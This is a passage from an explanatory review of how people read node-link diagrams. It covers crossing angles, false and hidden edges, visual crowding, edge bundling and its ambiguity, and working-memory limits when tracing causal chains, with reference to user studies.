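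People took longer when edges crossed at smaller angles. The relationship was curved, and Huang reports that crossings at 70 degrees or more were equivalent to no crossings. Wide crossings therefore seem to have almost no effect on someone following a single path.

Huang and Huang later noticed a flaw in the design, which placed the crossing lines closer together at smaller angles. If parallel lines cross a path every 10 millimetres, they are 10 millimetres apart at right angles to the path but only 1.7 millimetres apart at 10 degrees. In the curve-tracing experiments, close parallel lines slowed people down even when nothing crossed, so the spacing may explain some of the delay. A single shallow crossing might therefore slow people down less than the experiment suggests.

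Huang and Huang tested the effect in more ordinary diagrams by having 32 students find shortest paths in 200 drawings of random graphs. A spring layout produced the drawings, and nobody adjusted the crossings by hand. When the average crossing angle was smaller, the students took longer (r = −0.43) and were less accurate (r = 0.31 between angle and accuracy). Drawings with small angles also tended to have more crossings. When Huang and Huang controlled for the number of crossings, the angle no longer significantly predicted response time, but it still predicted accuracy.

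This was a weak test of the effect of crossing angle, because the average angles in these drawings ranged only from about 60 to 80 degrees. An average can also hide the crossing that causes trouble. Nine crossings at 80 degrees and one at 10 degrees average 73 degrees, but a reader might be slowed only by the 10-degree crossing.

The second experiment in *Larger crossing angles make graphs easier to read* supports this explanation. Thirty-seven people looked for shortest paths in drawings of real-world graphs. Of the four measures of crossing angle compared, the smallest angle on the path best predicted their performance. The 0.65 seconds that the 2002 equation adds for each crossing may therefore be an average over many crossings that add little time and a few that add much more.

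These results give designers an alternative to removing crossings. Many graphs can't be drawn without crossings, and finding the drawing with the fewest is too slow for large graphs. A layout program can instead accept a few more crossings and widen their angles. Some researchers have studied drawings in which every crossing is a right angle. That requirement is very restrictive, and it is stricter than readers need if 70 degrees is wide enough.

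### Seeing an edge that does not exist

If a straight edge from X to Z passes under a third node, Y, it looks the same as two aligned edges, X–Y and Y–Z. A careful reader can resolve a shallow crossing by looking longer, but here the drawing doesn't show which edges exist. A reader who gets the path wrong will probably make the same mistake when checking it.

A participant in the eye-tracking experiment by Yang and colleagues answered with a false edge of this kind. A reader who wrongly believes that X joins Y may also continue along any of Y's real edges and find paths from X that don't exist.

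A reader could also make the opposite mistake and take two edges for one. In the seven-node graph, the edges B–E and E–F form one straight line, which could look like a single edge from B to F that passes under E. The path A–B–F–G would then seem to have three hops, the same as the real shortest path, A–B–C–G. Moving E slightly up or down would bend the line and show that two edges meet there.

It is unclear how often edges that pass over nodes cause tracing errors. Dawson and colleagues predicted response times and errors slightly better when they counted the edges that passed over nodes on the shortest path. They did not vary these overlaps separately, so other features of the drawings may have contributed.

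Overlaps should become more common as nodes get larger. Suppose 75 nodes are scattered at random over a drawing 300 millimetres wide and 200 millimetres high, which gives each node an average of 800 square millimetres. An edge passes under a node if the node's centre lies in a strip along the edge that is as wide as the node. For an edge 60 millimetres long:

- If the nodes are dots 3 millimetres wide, the strip covers 180 square millimetres, and the edge passes under 0.2 nodes on average (180 ÷ 800).
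- If the nodes are labelled boxes with an average width of 20 millimetres, the strip covers 1,200 square millimetres, and the edge passes under 1.5 nodes.

Layout programs don't place nodes at random, and many try to keep them apart. But the comparison suggests that false edges could be a bigger problem in attribution graphs, whose nodes need readable labels, than in experiments that used dots.

Moving node Y off the edge is the surest solution. If there is no room, drawing the edge over Y instead of under it lets the reader see that the line continues. Arrowheads can also help, because an edge that only passes under Y has no arrowhead there. But if edges leaving Y also have no arrowhead at that end, a missing arrowhead shows only that the edge doesn't end at Y, and the edge could still start there.

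### Missing an edge among its neighbours

A reader can also overlook an edge. Shortest-path experiments rarely reveal this, because someone who misses an edge may report a longer path, and the experimenter can't tell why.

In another task in Huang's experiment, the same 16 people looked for the node with the most edges in the three drawings of the 32-node graph. Nobody made a mistake in the drawing without crossings on the path. One person made a mistake in the drawing with nearly right-angled crossings, and four made mistakes in the drawing with shallow crossings.

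Huang doubted that the crossings caused these errors. The eye-tracking videos showed people pausing near a node to count its edges and then moving straight to the next node, mostly ignoring the crossings. In the drawing with shallow crossings, the edges around the nodes with the most edges were also close together, which made them hard to count. The errors are consistent with people missing edges, but people could also have counted an edge twice or lost track of the total.

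Purchase found no such effect when she varied the smallest angle between neighbouring edges at a node. People made about as many errors with narrow angles as with wide ones, and the difference in response time was not significant. Her questions were about paths and about disconnecting two nodes, so participants could often answer without telling apart every edge at every node. Close edges may matter more when a reader has to find all of a node's connections.

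### Visual crowding

Visual crowding may explain why people overlook edges in busy areas. In *The uncrowded window of object recognition*, Pelli and Tillman (2008) say crowding happens when objects are so close together that their features combine into a jumble. A person may notice that something is there but be unable to tell what it is. Crowding mainly affects peripheral vision, which is vision away from the centre of gaze. *SideEye* (2017), which presents a program that simulates peripheral vision, argues that crowding limits it far more than the loss of sharpness or colour does.

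To recognise an object, people need a certain amount of clear space around it, called the critical spacing. In 1970, the vision scientist Herman Bouma proposed that the critical spacing for letters is roughly half the distance between the letter and the point where a person is looking. Both distances are in degrees of visual angle:

critical spacing ≈ 0.5 × distance from the centre of gaze

For someone sitting 60 centimetres from a screen, one degree of visual angle covers about 1 centimetre. The table shows how much space an item would need under Bouma's rule.

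| Distance from the centre of gaze on the screen | Distance in degrees | Critical spacing in degrees | Critical spacing on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 2.9° | 1.4° | 1.5 cm |
| 6 cm | 5.7° | 2.9° | 3 cm |
| 12 cm | 11.3° | 5.7° | 6 cm |

If a reader looks at one node, they should have trouble reading the label of another node 6 centimetres away when anything similar lies within 3 centimetres of that label. Dense diagrams usually have something that close, so the reader has to look directly at the second node, which reduces the critical spacing.

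Enlarging the whole diagram doesn't solve the problem. If the drawing doubles in size, the second node is 12 centimetres away and needs 6 centimetres of clear space. Its neighbours are twice as far from it, but the critical spacing has also doubled. Spreading out only the crowded nodes would help.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the angle needed to tell apart two straight edges that leave the same node. If the reader looks at the node, the separation between the edges grows in proportion to their distance from the centre of gaze. It is half that distance when the angle between them is about 29 degrees. At smaller angles, the edges would be within each other's critical spacing along their whole length, so the reader could not separate them by following them outwards without moving their eyes.

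That estimate is probably too high. Crowding is usually weaker between items side by side at the same distance from the centre of gaze than between items in line with it. Pelli and Tillman also report that it is weaker between dissimilar objects, so giving neighbouring edges different colours might help. Half the distance is only a rule of thumb, even for letters and other eye-chart symbols. *The generality of the critical spacing for crowded optotypes* (Coates, Ludowici and Chung, 2021) reanalyses earlier studies to find out what changes the critical spacing.

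The link between crowding and missed edges is an inference. Pelli and Tillman review research on letters, faces, striped patterns and reading, and argue that the same principle applies to all objects. But an edge is a long, thin line that a person can trace from end to end, so crowding may affect it differently. An experimenter could test the link by having people look at a node, showing its edges too briefly for an eye movement, and asking how many there were. If crowding is responsible, people should count too few when the angles between the edges are small, and enlarging the whole drawing should make little difference.

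### Do crossings away from the path matter?

Researchers have disagreed about whether every crossing in a drawing slows readers down or only those on the path they are looking for. In Purchase's experiment, people took an average of 66 seconds to answer all three questions about a drawing with few crossings and 140 seconds for one with many, and their average number of errors rose from 0.29 to 0.80. Crossings had a larger effect than any of the other four features she tested, but she did not distinguish between crossings on the path and those elsewhere.

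In 2002, Ware and colleagues found that crossings on the shortest path significantly affected response time, but the total number of crossings in the drawing did not. By contrast, Körner and Albert found that same year that crossings slowed people's answers even when none involved the lines they needed. Their participants used small hierarchical graphs of a person's preferences to answer questions such as whether that person would rather travel to London and Berlin than to Paris. Körner and Albert attributed the slower answers to the "general disarrangement" of the crossed drawings.

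Only Ware and colleagues had highlighted the end nodes, and Huang proposed that this explains the disagreement. When the end nodes are highlighted, readers can focus on the paths between them, so only nearby crossings matter. Without highlighting, readers have to remember where the end nodes are or keep checking, so they also encounter crossings elsewhere.

Huang's results give the proposal little support. The 20-node graph from the previous section appeared in drawings with 3, 12 and 37 crossings. With the end nodes highlighted, people took 13.6, 13.3 and 16.1 seconds, and the differences were not significant. If the total number of crossings had started to matter without highlighting, the times should have risen more steeply. Instead they were 15.7, 21.9 and 15.1 seconds, and people were fastest with the most crossings. The position of the shortest path also differed between the drawings,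 which could have hidden an effect, but the videos showed no sign that crossings distracted people while they looked for the end nodes.

Huang and Huang tested 200 drawings with the end nodes highlighted, and the total number of crossings still predicted response time (r = 0.59). This seems to contradict Huang's proposal, but the graphs had between 10 and 50 nodes, and larger graphs tend to have more crossings and more paths to search. Huang and Huang did not separate the effect of crossings from that of size, or count the crossings on the path on their own.

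The table compares the five studies.

| Study | Nodes per graph | End nodes highlighted? | Crossings linked to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 16 | Yes | Whole drawing (path not tested separately) |
| Körner and Albert | 9 | No | Whole drawing |
| Ware and colleagues | 42 | Yes | Shortest path only |
| Huang and Huang | 10–50 | Yes | Whole drawing (path not tested separately) |
| Dawson and colleagues | 75 | Yes | Paths that people were likely to try |

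Graph size fits this pattern better than highlighting does. Dawson and colleagues suggested that crossings matter only where people search. If so, graph size should fit better, because readers may look at nearly all of a graph with 9 or 16 nodes but only part of one with 42 or 75.

Highlighting could still make a difference by changing how much of the drawing people search. An experimenter could test this by keeping the graph and its shortest path the same, adding crossings only in areas far from that path, and showing each drawing with and without highlighted end nodes. If Huang is right, the added crossings should slow people down only when the end nodes are not highlighted. Eye tracking would also show whether people look at the crossings that delay them.

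## What edge bundling shows and what it hides

Edge bundling reduces clutter by merging edges that run in similar directions into one strand that fans out at the ends, whereas most other remedies keep edges apart. The nodes stay in place, and the space between strands becomes clearer. A reader can see which parts of the diagram have many connections between them, but may no longer be able to tell which nodes at opposite ends of a strand are connected to each other.

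### Bundling along a tree

Danny Holten's hierarchical edge bundling, published in 2006, works for nodes that already belong to a tree. For example, functions in a computer program belong to files, and files belong to folders. Suppose a function in folder X calls a function in folder Y. The route between them in the tree climbs from the first function through its file and folder X to the program as a whole, then descends through folder Y and a file to the second function. The algorithm draws the edge between the two functions as a smooth curve that bends towards this route without following it exactly.

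All calls from X to Y share the middle of their route, so their curves come together there and spread out near the functions. A strength setting controls how closely the curves follow the tree. At the lowest strength the edges are straight, and at the highest they overlap for much of their length.

Many graphs have no such tree, and the method Holten and van Wijk (2009) present in *Force-Directed Edge Bundling for Graph Visualization* doesn't need one. A program could build a tree by grouping the nodes, but they point out that it isn't obvious which grouping method would produce strands that reflect the graph's main patterns.

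### Bundling by attraction

Force-directed bundling starts from an ordinary drawing with straight edges and works as follows:

1. Fix the nodes in place and put points along each edge, one at first and 32 by the end.
2. Join neighbouring points on the same edge with springs, which resist bending.
3. Make each point attract the corresponding point on other edges, more strongly the closer they are.
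4. Move every point a small step in the direction of the total force on it, and repeat.

Holten and van Wijk found that this bundled too much. Stiffer springs reduced the bundling everywhere, including where they wanted it. They therefore multiplied the attraction between two edges by a compatibility score between 0 and 1, which is the product of four measures:

- **Angle** = |cos α|, where α is the angle between the edges. Parallel edges score 1 and perpendicular edges score 0.
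- **Scale** = 2 ÷ (average length ÷ shorter length + longer length ÷ average length). Edges of equal length score 1. (The paper prints a multiplication in place of the first division, but only division gives equal edges the score of 1 that it describes.)
- **Position** = average length ÷ (average length + distance between the midpoints). The score falls as the edges get further apart.
- **Visibility** measures whether the edges face each other. Imagine a band extending at right angles from the whole length of one edge. The score is 1 if the midpoint of the other edge's line lies in the middle of the band, and 0 if it lies at the side of the band or beyond. The algorithm calculates this from both edges and keeps the lower score.

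The table applies the measures to a horizontal edge 10 centimetres long and four other edges.

| Other edge | Angle | Scale | Position | Visibility | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm long, parallel, directly above by 2 cm | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 10 cm long, crossing at both midpoints at 60° | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 cm long, parallel, centred 2 cm above | 1 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.37 |
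| 10 cm long, parallel, 2 cm above, shifted 4 cm sideways | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Because the algorithm multiplies the measures, one low score is enough to keep two edges mostly apart. None of the measures depends on which nodes the edges join, so the pair in the top row has the highest compatibility even if its four end nodes have no other connection in the graph.

Other settings control the shape of the strands. Raising the spring constant makes every edge stiffer and reduces bundling. If the attraction falls with the square of the distance instead of the distance itself, the pull is concentrated on close neighbours, which gives tighter strands but sharper curves. Smoothing removes small kinks. The algorithm can skip pairs of edges whose compatibility is below a threshold such as 0.05, which often leaves a quarter to half of the pairs to calculate. On a 2009 desktop computer, bundling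 a graph of US airline routes with 235 nodes and 2,101 edges took 19 seconds.

Readers can also undo some of the bundling. A straightening setting moves each point back toward its place on the original straight edge. A little straightening widens each strand, so that its width indicates how many edges it contains, and full straightening restores the original drawing. For drawings without straightening, Holten and van Wijk used colour to show how many edges overlap at each point.

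They describe the resulting bundles as "easy to follow", but did not test this with readers and listed controlled experiments as future work. They judged how well someone could follow a whole bundle and roughly identify where its edges begin and end, which is easier than following one edge through it.

### Five edges and 25 apparent connections

Suppose five source nodes stand in a column on the left and five target nodes in a column on the right. Each source has one edge to a different target. If all five edges merge into a single strand, a reader can follow it from any source to any target. The reader can therefore trace 5 × 5 = 25 source-target pairs, of which five are real and 20 are false.

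With *n* edges of this kind, the drawing allows *n*² pairs, of which *n*² − *n* are false. Two merged edges give two false pairs out of four, and ten give 90 out of 100. Several thin strands are therefore much less ambiguous than one thick one. Dividing the five edges between a strand of two and a strand of three, for example, would reduce the false pairs from 20 to eight (2 + 6).

Knowing that each of the five sources has exactly one target helps only a little, because there are still 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to pair the ends, and the merged drawing looks the same for all of them. Where edges overlap completely, the drawing no longer shows which source connects to which target, so looking longer doesn't help. Readers can't use good continuation to pick out the right path either, because bundling algorithms make every route in and out of the strand smooth.

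The false pairs multiply along a path. If the five targets are also the sources of a second strand like the first, a reader starting from one node sees five possible middle nodes and five possible ends from each, or 25 two-hop paths, of which only one is real. A third strand raises the number of apparent paths to 125, and still only one is real.

Researchers measure this problem with a quantity called ambiguity. *Fast and Faithful Edge Bundling using Spectral Sparsification* (2026) defines it as the number of false neighbours a reader could see in the bundled drawing, divided by the total number of true and false neighbours. For direct connections in the five-edge example, this is 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8. Two other common measures are ink, how much of the page the lines use, and distortion, the average factor by which bundling lengthens the edges.

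To compare the three, suppose the nodes in each column are 1 centimetre apart and the columns are 10 centimetres apart. In the bundled drawing, each edge runs diagonally to a shared horizontal strand 6 centimetres long, follows it, and then runs diagonally to its other node. The total length of line is used as the measure of ink.

| Measure | Straight edges | One strand |
|---|---|---|
| Total length of line | 50 cm | 30 cm |
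| Distortion | 1 | 1.09 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0.8 |

In a bundled diagram, a reader who guessed a source's target would be right one time in five. A designer who checked only ink and edge length would still favor bundling, because it uses two fifths less ink and lengthens the edges by only 9 percent.

The example makes bundling look worse than it usually is, because the five parallel edges were clear before bundling. People bundle graphs with hundreds or thousands of edges, and Yoghourdjian and colleagues found that readers often can't find paths in graphs that large. Bundling may therefore remove little that those readers could have used, though it removes much more when a graph is small enough to trace.

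### What studies of readers have found

Researchers generally expect edge bundling to help readers see overall flow but make single edges harder to follow. *Towards Faithful Graph Visualizations* (2017) gives the standard example of bundled air routes over the United States, where the main hubs and flight corridors seem easier to identify but the added bends make individual paths difficult to follow. The paper also reports that there were no known experiments on how well people read bundled drawings.

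A few user studies of edge bundling do exist, including *An empirical study on the impact of edge bundling on user comprehension of graphs* (McGee and Dingliana, 2012). In *Comparison of Node-Link and Hierarchical Edge Bundling Layouts*, computer science practitioners answered overview and detail questions about dependencies in software systems, using graphs of several hundred to several thousand nodes. These graphs are closer to the ones people bundle in practice than the small graphs in most path-tracing experiments. But Xu and colleagues caution that the results of a comparison of this kind are hard to generalise because it had only five participants, all software developers.

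The finding that people made more mistakes with heavily curved edges is indirect evidence about bundling. Bundled edges are often long and curved, so they may be harder to trace even where they don't overlap.

Wallinger, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Perceive Bundling?*, studied whether people notice false connections. Their participants had technical expertise but knew nothing about bundling algorithms. They looked at bundled and straight-line drawings of social networks whose nodes had positions in space, marked what they saw and described it aloud. They generally preferred the bundled drawings, but in tightly bundled ones they tended to follow the false connections, even while saying these drawings were more ambiguous.

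This suggests that a general warning about ambiguity won't stop readers from making mistakes. They may know that a strand is unclear and still take the route that looks most natural. The study was qualitative, with open-ended tasks, so it shows how people go wrong but not how often. In the experiments on curved edges, preference barely correlated with performance, so the preference for bundled drawings isn't evidence that people read them better.

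Participants also assigned more or fewer nodes to a cluster depending on where the bundled edges ran. Two bundling algorithms could therefore give readers different impressions of the same network's structure, even with every node in the same place. Participants, who did not know the data, also used analogies to describe the bundled drawings, which Wallinger and colleagues suggest may have led them to see meanings that weren't there.

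Wallinger and Kobourov (2026), in *A Task Taxonomy for Edge and Trail Bundling*, examined what researchers say bundling is for. They collected 102 papers and found 444 mentions of bundling tasks in 49 of them. A language model searched the papers first, and a person checked every mention it found. About three quarters of the mentions concerned node-link diagrams. The rest concerned recorded trails, such as flight paths, and charts that draw each record in a dataset as a line.

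| What the reader considers | Example of a question | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| One edge | Do these two nodes share an edge? | 76 |
| One or more bundles | Which of these bundles is thicker? | 186 |
| The whole drawing | What are the main patterns? | 136 |
| Several drawings | How did the flows change over time? | 46 |

No paper mentioned the tasks of describing a single edge's properties or comparing two single edges. Wallinger and Kobourov conclude that bundling makes these tasks impractical because the reader would first have to separate the bundled edges. This is plausible, but the papers may also have left the tasks out because their authors were interested in other questions.

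The counts show what researchers discuss, not how well people perform. Finding or tracing one edge, or reading a value from it, accounted for 52 of the 76 single-edge mentions, but a mention counted whether bundling helped or hindered the task. In 31 of the 49 papers, researchers said that bundling helps readers find the main groups of connections, while only eight papers considered whether a visible bundle is real or a product of the algorithm. Wallinger and Kobourov also report that experiments testing people on particular tasks remain rare.

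### Confluent drawings

A confluent drawing merges edges into a strand only if the graph contains every connection the strand implies. If each of five sources has an edge to each of five targets, the drawing can replace those 25 edges with five lines running into a strand and five running out, and every source and target that appear connected are connected in the graph. When each source has only one target, as in the earlier example, the edges have to stay separate.

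If one edge is missing, so that the first source connects to only four of the five targets, that source can't join the same strand as the others. A confluent drawing could use one strand for the other four sources and a second for the first source and its four targets. The method therefore saves the most space in graphs where many nodes have the same neighbours.

Researchers proposed confluent drawings in 2003 to avoid crossings, but Holten and van Wijk noted that some graphs have no crossing-free confluent drawing. A later algorithm by Bach, Henry Riche and colleagues, in *Confluent Graphs*, accepts any network, so some of its drawings must contain crossings. Where two strands cross at a shallow angle, a reader may mistake the crossing for a junction and switch strands.

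A reader also has to know that only smooth routes represent connections. Lines from two sources meet where they enter a strand, and a reader who turned back sharply there would see a false connection between the sources. This mistake is probably less common than following a false connection in an ordinary bundle, because good continuation makes readers less likely to follow sharp turns.

Bach and colleagues compared confluent drawings with ordinary bundling, metro-map-style edge routing, and power graphs, which put nodes with the same neighbours in a box and draw one edge to the box. Non-experts could read small confluent drawings without difficulty, and were more likely to see the correct connections in them than in drawings made with existing bundling techniques. Large graphs with many junctions could be harder to read.

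### Edge-path bundling

Confluent drawing has to arrange the nodes as part of the bundling, which is a problem on a map, where their positions are already set. *Edge-Path Bundling* (2021) presents a less restrictive method that keeps the existing layout. For each long edge, it searches for the shortest path between the same two nodes along other edges and draws the long edge beside that path. Designers can adjust how far an edge may stray from its original straight line.

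This method merges edges only where the graph contains a real path along the strand, so unrelated edges never merge. In the example with five sources and five targets, no other path joins a source to its target, so all five edges stay straight. The method also works with directed edges. In a drawing of migration within the United States, it showed the flow from California to Texas dividing into three streams, a split that the other techniques in the comparison did not show.

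Readers still can't be sure whether two nodes are directly connected. Suppose the seven-node graph gains a ninth edge, from A straight to G. With the coordinates from the section on branches, this edge is 8 units long. The shortest existing path on the page is A–B–E–F–G, at about 8.5 units, although A–B–C–G has fewer hops. If the algorithm compares paths by their length on the page, it will draw the new edge beside A–B–E–F–G.

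The shortest path from A to G is now one hop, but a reader who follows the strand passes B, E and F and may count four. Someone who notices the extra line might instead think it joins A to F. Either way, the reader correctly sees that a path exists but miscounts its hops. This may not matter to someone who wants to know whether goods can get from A to G, but it would produce a wrong answer in a shortest-path task.

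### When the pairing of the ends matters

To decide whether bundling suits a question, one can imagine swapping the ends of the edges within a strand, so that each source connects to a different target. If the answer stays the same, the reader doesn't need the information that the strand hides. On a flight map, the swap wouldn't change the number of flights between the east and west coasts or which corridor is busiest. But it could add or remove a direct flight from Boston to San Diego, and so change any route that depends on that flight.

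Tracing a path usually fails this test because each hop depends on which two nodes an edge joins. Bundling can still help if the designer knows the path in advance and merges only edges outside it, which would leave more space around the edges the reader has to follow.

On a screen, a reader can use the bundled view to find a region of interest and then separate its edges. Wallinger and Kobourov cite lenses that push edges apart around a chosen spot and tools that unbundle only selected edges. Straightening the whole drawing, as Holten and van Wijk proposed, also recovers the original edges, but it brings back all the clutter. A printed diagram offers none of these options, so its designer must bundle the edges to show the overall flow, leave them unbundled so readers can trace them individually, or print both versions.

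## Holding a chain of steps in working memory

Even when a diagram keeps its edges apart, a reader can trace a path correctly without understanding it. To understand it, they have to work out what happens at each node from what happened at earlier ones. They keep and use those earlier results in working memory, which can hold only a little information at a time.

Working memory has to store some things and combine others. To add 79 and 86 in their head, a person adds 9 and 6 to get 15, sets the 5 aside and carries the 1. They then store the 5 without using it while they combine 7, 8 and 1 to get the next result.

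### Variables that a reader must consider together

Psychologists had often measured working memory by the number of items a person can store. In *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) argued that the limit on reasoning is better measured by relational complexity, the number of interacting variables a person has to consider together in one step.

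One of their examples is choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money someone has, the relation is binary because it has two variables, money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more to people with plenty of money, the relation is ternary, because the effect of importance can't be determined without considering money. If hunger also leads people to spend freely, except when they are really poor, the relation is quaternary.

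A task is only as complex as its hardest step, however many steps it has. Halford and colleagues point out that counting peas in a box takes many steps but demands little at any moment. But most people find their nine-word example, "The boy the girl the man saw met slept," very hard to understand. It means that the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept. A reader has to hold three nouns in memory until the verbs arrive, then work out who did what to whom all at once. "The man saw the girl who met the boy who slept" gives the same facts, but the reader can work out each one before moving on.

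Halford and colleagues estimate that adults can process about one quaternary relation at a time, although they call this a soft limit. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* reports that most two-year-olds can relate two things in a single decision and most five-year-olds three.

People can handle more complex problems by splitting them into steps, which the theory calls segmentation. For example, if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Counting back five days from Friday gives Sunday as the day before yesterday, so today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. Each step is easy, but according to Halford and colleagues, people feel the load most when they plan the steps, because they have to see how the parts of the question fit together before they can separate them. The edges of a diagram can make this planning easier by showing an order for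 the steps.

The other method, conceptual chunking, treats several variables as one. *Planning Following Stroke* uses the example of velocity, which is distance divided by time. A speedometer represents velocity as one variable, the position of the pointer, which shows how fast the car is going but not how its velocity would change if the same distance took longer. Grouping features into a supernode should similarly give the reader less to keep in mind, but hide how the features relate to each other.

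### A long chain and a node with three inputs

Suppose six nodes form a chain, P → Q → R → S → T → U, and each node is either on or off. R takes the opposite state to Q, while Q, S, T and U each match the node before them. If P is on, then Q is on and R, S, T and U are off. At each hop, the reader needs only the state of the last node and the rule for the next to decide whether the next node is on or off. Ten more nodes would take longer to read and allow more errors to accumulate, but no single step would be harder.

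Suppose another diagram has only four nodes, with edges from X, Y and Z to N. Each input is on or off, and N has a value of 2 or 6.

| Y | Z | N when X is off | N when X is on | Effect of turning X on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| On | Off | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| Off | On | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| On | On | 2 | 6 | +4 |

X raises N in two rows and lowers it in the other two. N averages 4 over the four rows whether X is on or off, so a reader who considers X alone will conclude that it does nothing. Considering X and Y together doesn't help, because N can still be either 2 or 6, depending on Z. The reader has to relate all three inputs to N at once, which is a quaternary relation, even though no path in the diagram has more than one hop.

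A node with three inputs isn't always this difficult. If X always adds 1 to N, Y always adds 3 and Z always subtracts 2, the reader can take the inputs one at a time and keep a running total. This diagram would have the same nodes and edges as the harder one, so the reader can't judge how hard a node is to understand just by counting its edges. The reader also needs to know whether the effect of one input depends on the others.

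Many diagrams combine both kinds of step. In the diagram for the Dallas prompt, the step from "Dallas" to "Texas" is binary. The step from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin" is ternary, because "Texas" alone could lead to Houston, and "capital" alone could lead to any capital city. The reader has to remember "capital" while working out the step from "Dallas" to "Texas".

### How many interacting variables people can interpret

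In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues tested how many variables people can handle at once. They used graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. People can't easily split such a problem into smaller ones. According to the University of Queensland (2005), 30 academics completed written descriptions of bar graphs.

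People were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones. With five-way interactions, they did no better than chance. The researchers concluded that four variables are at the limit of what people can process.

The University of Queensland announcement also included a warning that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of a task and make the wrong decision. Someone reading node N, for example, might ignore Z and conclude that N is 6 when exactly one of X and Y is on, which is right when Z is off but wrong when Z is on. Because the simplified rule is clear and often works, they may not realise that they have left Z out.

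Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, gave 86 college students a similar multiple-choice task, with four answer options and graphs of people's cake preferences. In a two-way interaction, for example, the preference for fresh over frozen cakes might be stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate ones. Adding icing made the interaction three-way, and adding richness made it four-way.

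A four-way interaction also takes more words and bars to present than a three-way one, so Du and Sun compared it with two separate three-way interactions. They likewise compared one three-way interaction with two separate two-way interactions. Each student solved two problems of each kind, giving 172 answers per row of the table.

| Problem | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate two-way interactions | 158 (92%) | 24.5 s |
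| One three-way interaction | 144 (84%) | 36.0 s |
| Two separate three-way interactions | 144 (84%) | 51.6 s |
| One four-way interaction | 123 (72%) | 64.9 s |

Students took about 16 seconds longer with two three-way interactions than with one, but were just as accurate. When they had to consider a similar amount of information at once, in a single four-way interaction, accuracy fell by 12 percentage points. This supports the distinction between more steps and a more complex step. However, students solved the pairs later in the experiment than the single three-way interactions, so practice may have hidden some of the difficulty of doing two.

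Students did much better than the 25 percent expected from guessing, even with four-way interactions. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of variables grew, which fits a soft limit better than a fixed number of slots.

The number also depends on how researchers count. By the 1998 definition, a four-way interaction relates five variables: the four inputs and the result. The wording of the cake task reduced this to four by treating "the difference between fresh and frozen" as one variable. Node N has three inputs, so it corresponds to a three-way interaction in the table, which most students could interpret. With a fourth interacting input, it would correspond to the last row.

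### Following causes through a pulley system

Working out how a pulley system moves is closer to following a path, because each part moves the next. Hegarty's *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning* reviews her 1992 study of this task and later experiments. People saw a still diagram and judged statements about it, such as that the middle pulley turns counterclockwise when someone pulls the free end of the rope.

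Participants seemed to work along the causal chain one part at a time. They took longer to answer questions about parts further along the chain, and they looked at the part in question and the parts before it, but not at those after it. People with low spatial ability made most of their errors on parts late in the chain. They made more errors overall than people with high spatial ability but took about as long.

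Hegarty built a computer simulation to examine how memory limits could produce this pattern. It processed a two-pulley system in 12 cycles, first reading in information about a part and then computing how that part moved.

| Part, in causal order | Cycle in which the simulation worked out its motion |
|---|---|
| First rope strand | 2 |
| Second rope strand | 4 |
| Third rope strand and first pulley | 6 |
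| Fourth rope strand | 8 |
| Second pulley | 10 |
| Weight | 12 |

Each part in memory had an activation between 0 and 1, and the simulation could use a part only if its activation was at least 0.5. Hegarty limited the total activation. By cycle 9, the simulation needed to hold seven parts. Split equally, a total of 4 would give each part about 0.57, which is just enough, but a total of 3 would give each only about 0.43. The simulation with the lower limit stopped at cycle 8, before it reached the second pulley or the weight.

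When Hegarty had the simulation discard parts it no longer needed, it could finish with a total of 3. So people who do better at this task may have more memory or may manage the same amount better. The simulation can't show which is true or establish that people hold three or four parts, because Hegarty chose the limits to test whether they would produce the observed errors.

A reader who only wants to know the state of the last node in a simple chain could save memory in the same way, by forgetting each result after using it. But a reader needs to remember earlier results if a later node also depends on them, or if they want to explain the whole chain afterwards.

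In another experiment, remembering visual and spatial information interfered with the pulley task more than remembering verbal information did. Remembering earlier nodes by name rather than by position may therefore help someone trace a diagram, although this experiment did not test that.

### Mental effort in large graphs

People looking for the shortest path also have to remember which nodes they have tried, how many hops they have counted and the best path so far. Yoghourdjian and colleagues measured signs of mental effort during this task in their 2020 experiment. The table gives the graph sizes at which people were wrong or unsure more than half the time:

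| Edges per node | Nodes | Edges at the smallest such size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 or more | 200 |
| 4 | 75 or more | 300 |
| 6 | 50 or more | 300 |

The sizes went up in steps of 25 nodes, so people could have begun to fail anywhere between each size in the table and the next size down.

Participants wore a heart-rate monitor and a cap with 32 electrodes that recorded electrical activity in the brain, while an eye tracker measured their pupils. They looked at a blank screen for five seconds before each graph, which gave the researchers a resting pupil size for comparison. In the brain recordings, the researchers examined theta activity, a rhythm of about 4 to 8 cycles per second that tends to increase with mental effort.

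Pupil size and most of the brain measures rose with difficulty and then fell, so their overall correlations with difficulty were close to zero (0.09 for pupil size and between −0.02 and 0.05 for theta activity at the nine electrodes the researchers analysed). The researchers could see the rise and fall when they sorted the trials into five difficulty levels.

Yoghourdjian and colleagues think that people stopped trying when the task became too hard. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Although the researchers left out trials that ended in "unsure", some people in the remaining trials may have given up and then guessed. The brain measurements also covered only the last five seconds before each answer, so they would show little effort from someone who had worked hard for a minute and then given up.

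Larger graphs also made the screen slightly darker, which widens the pupils and could explain part of the initial rise but not the later fall. Heart-rate variability increased overall instead of falling on the hardest tasks, and the researchers suggest that stress may have affected it.

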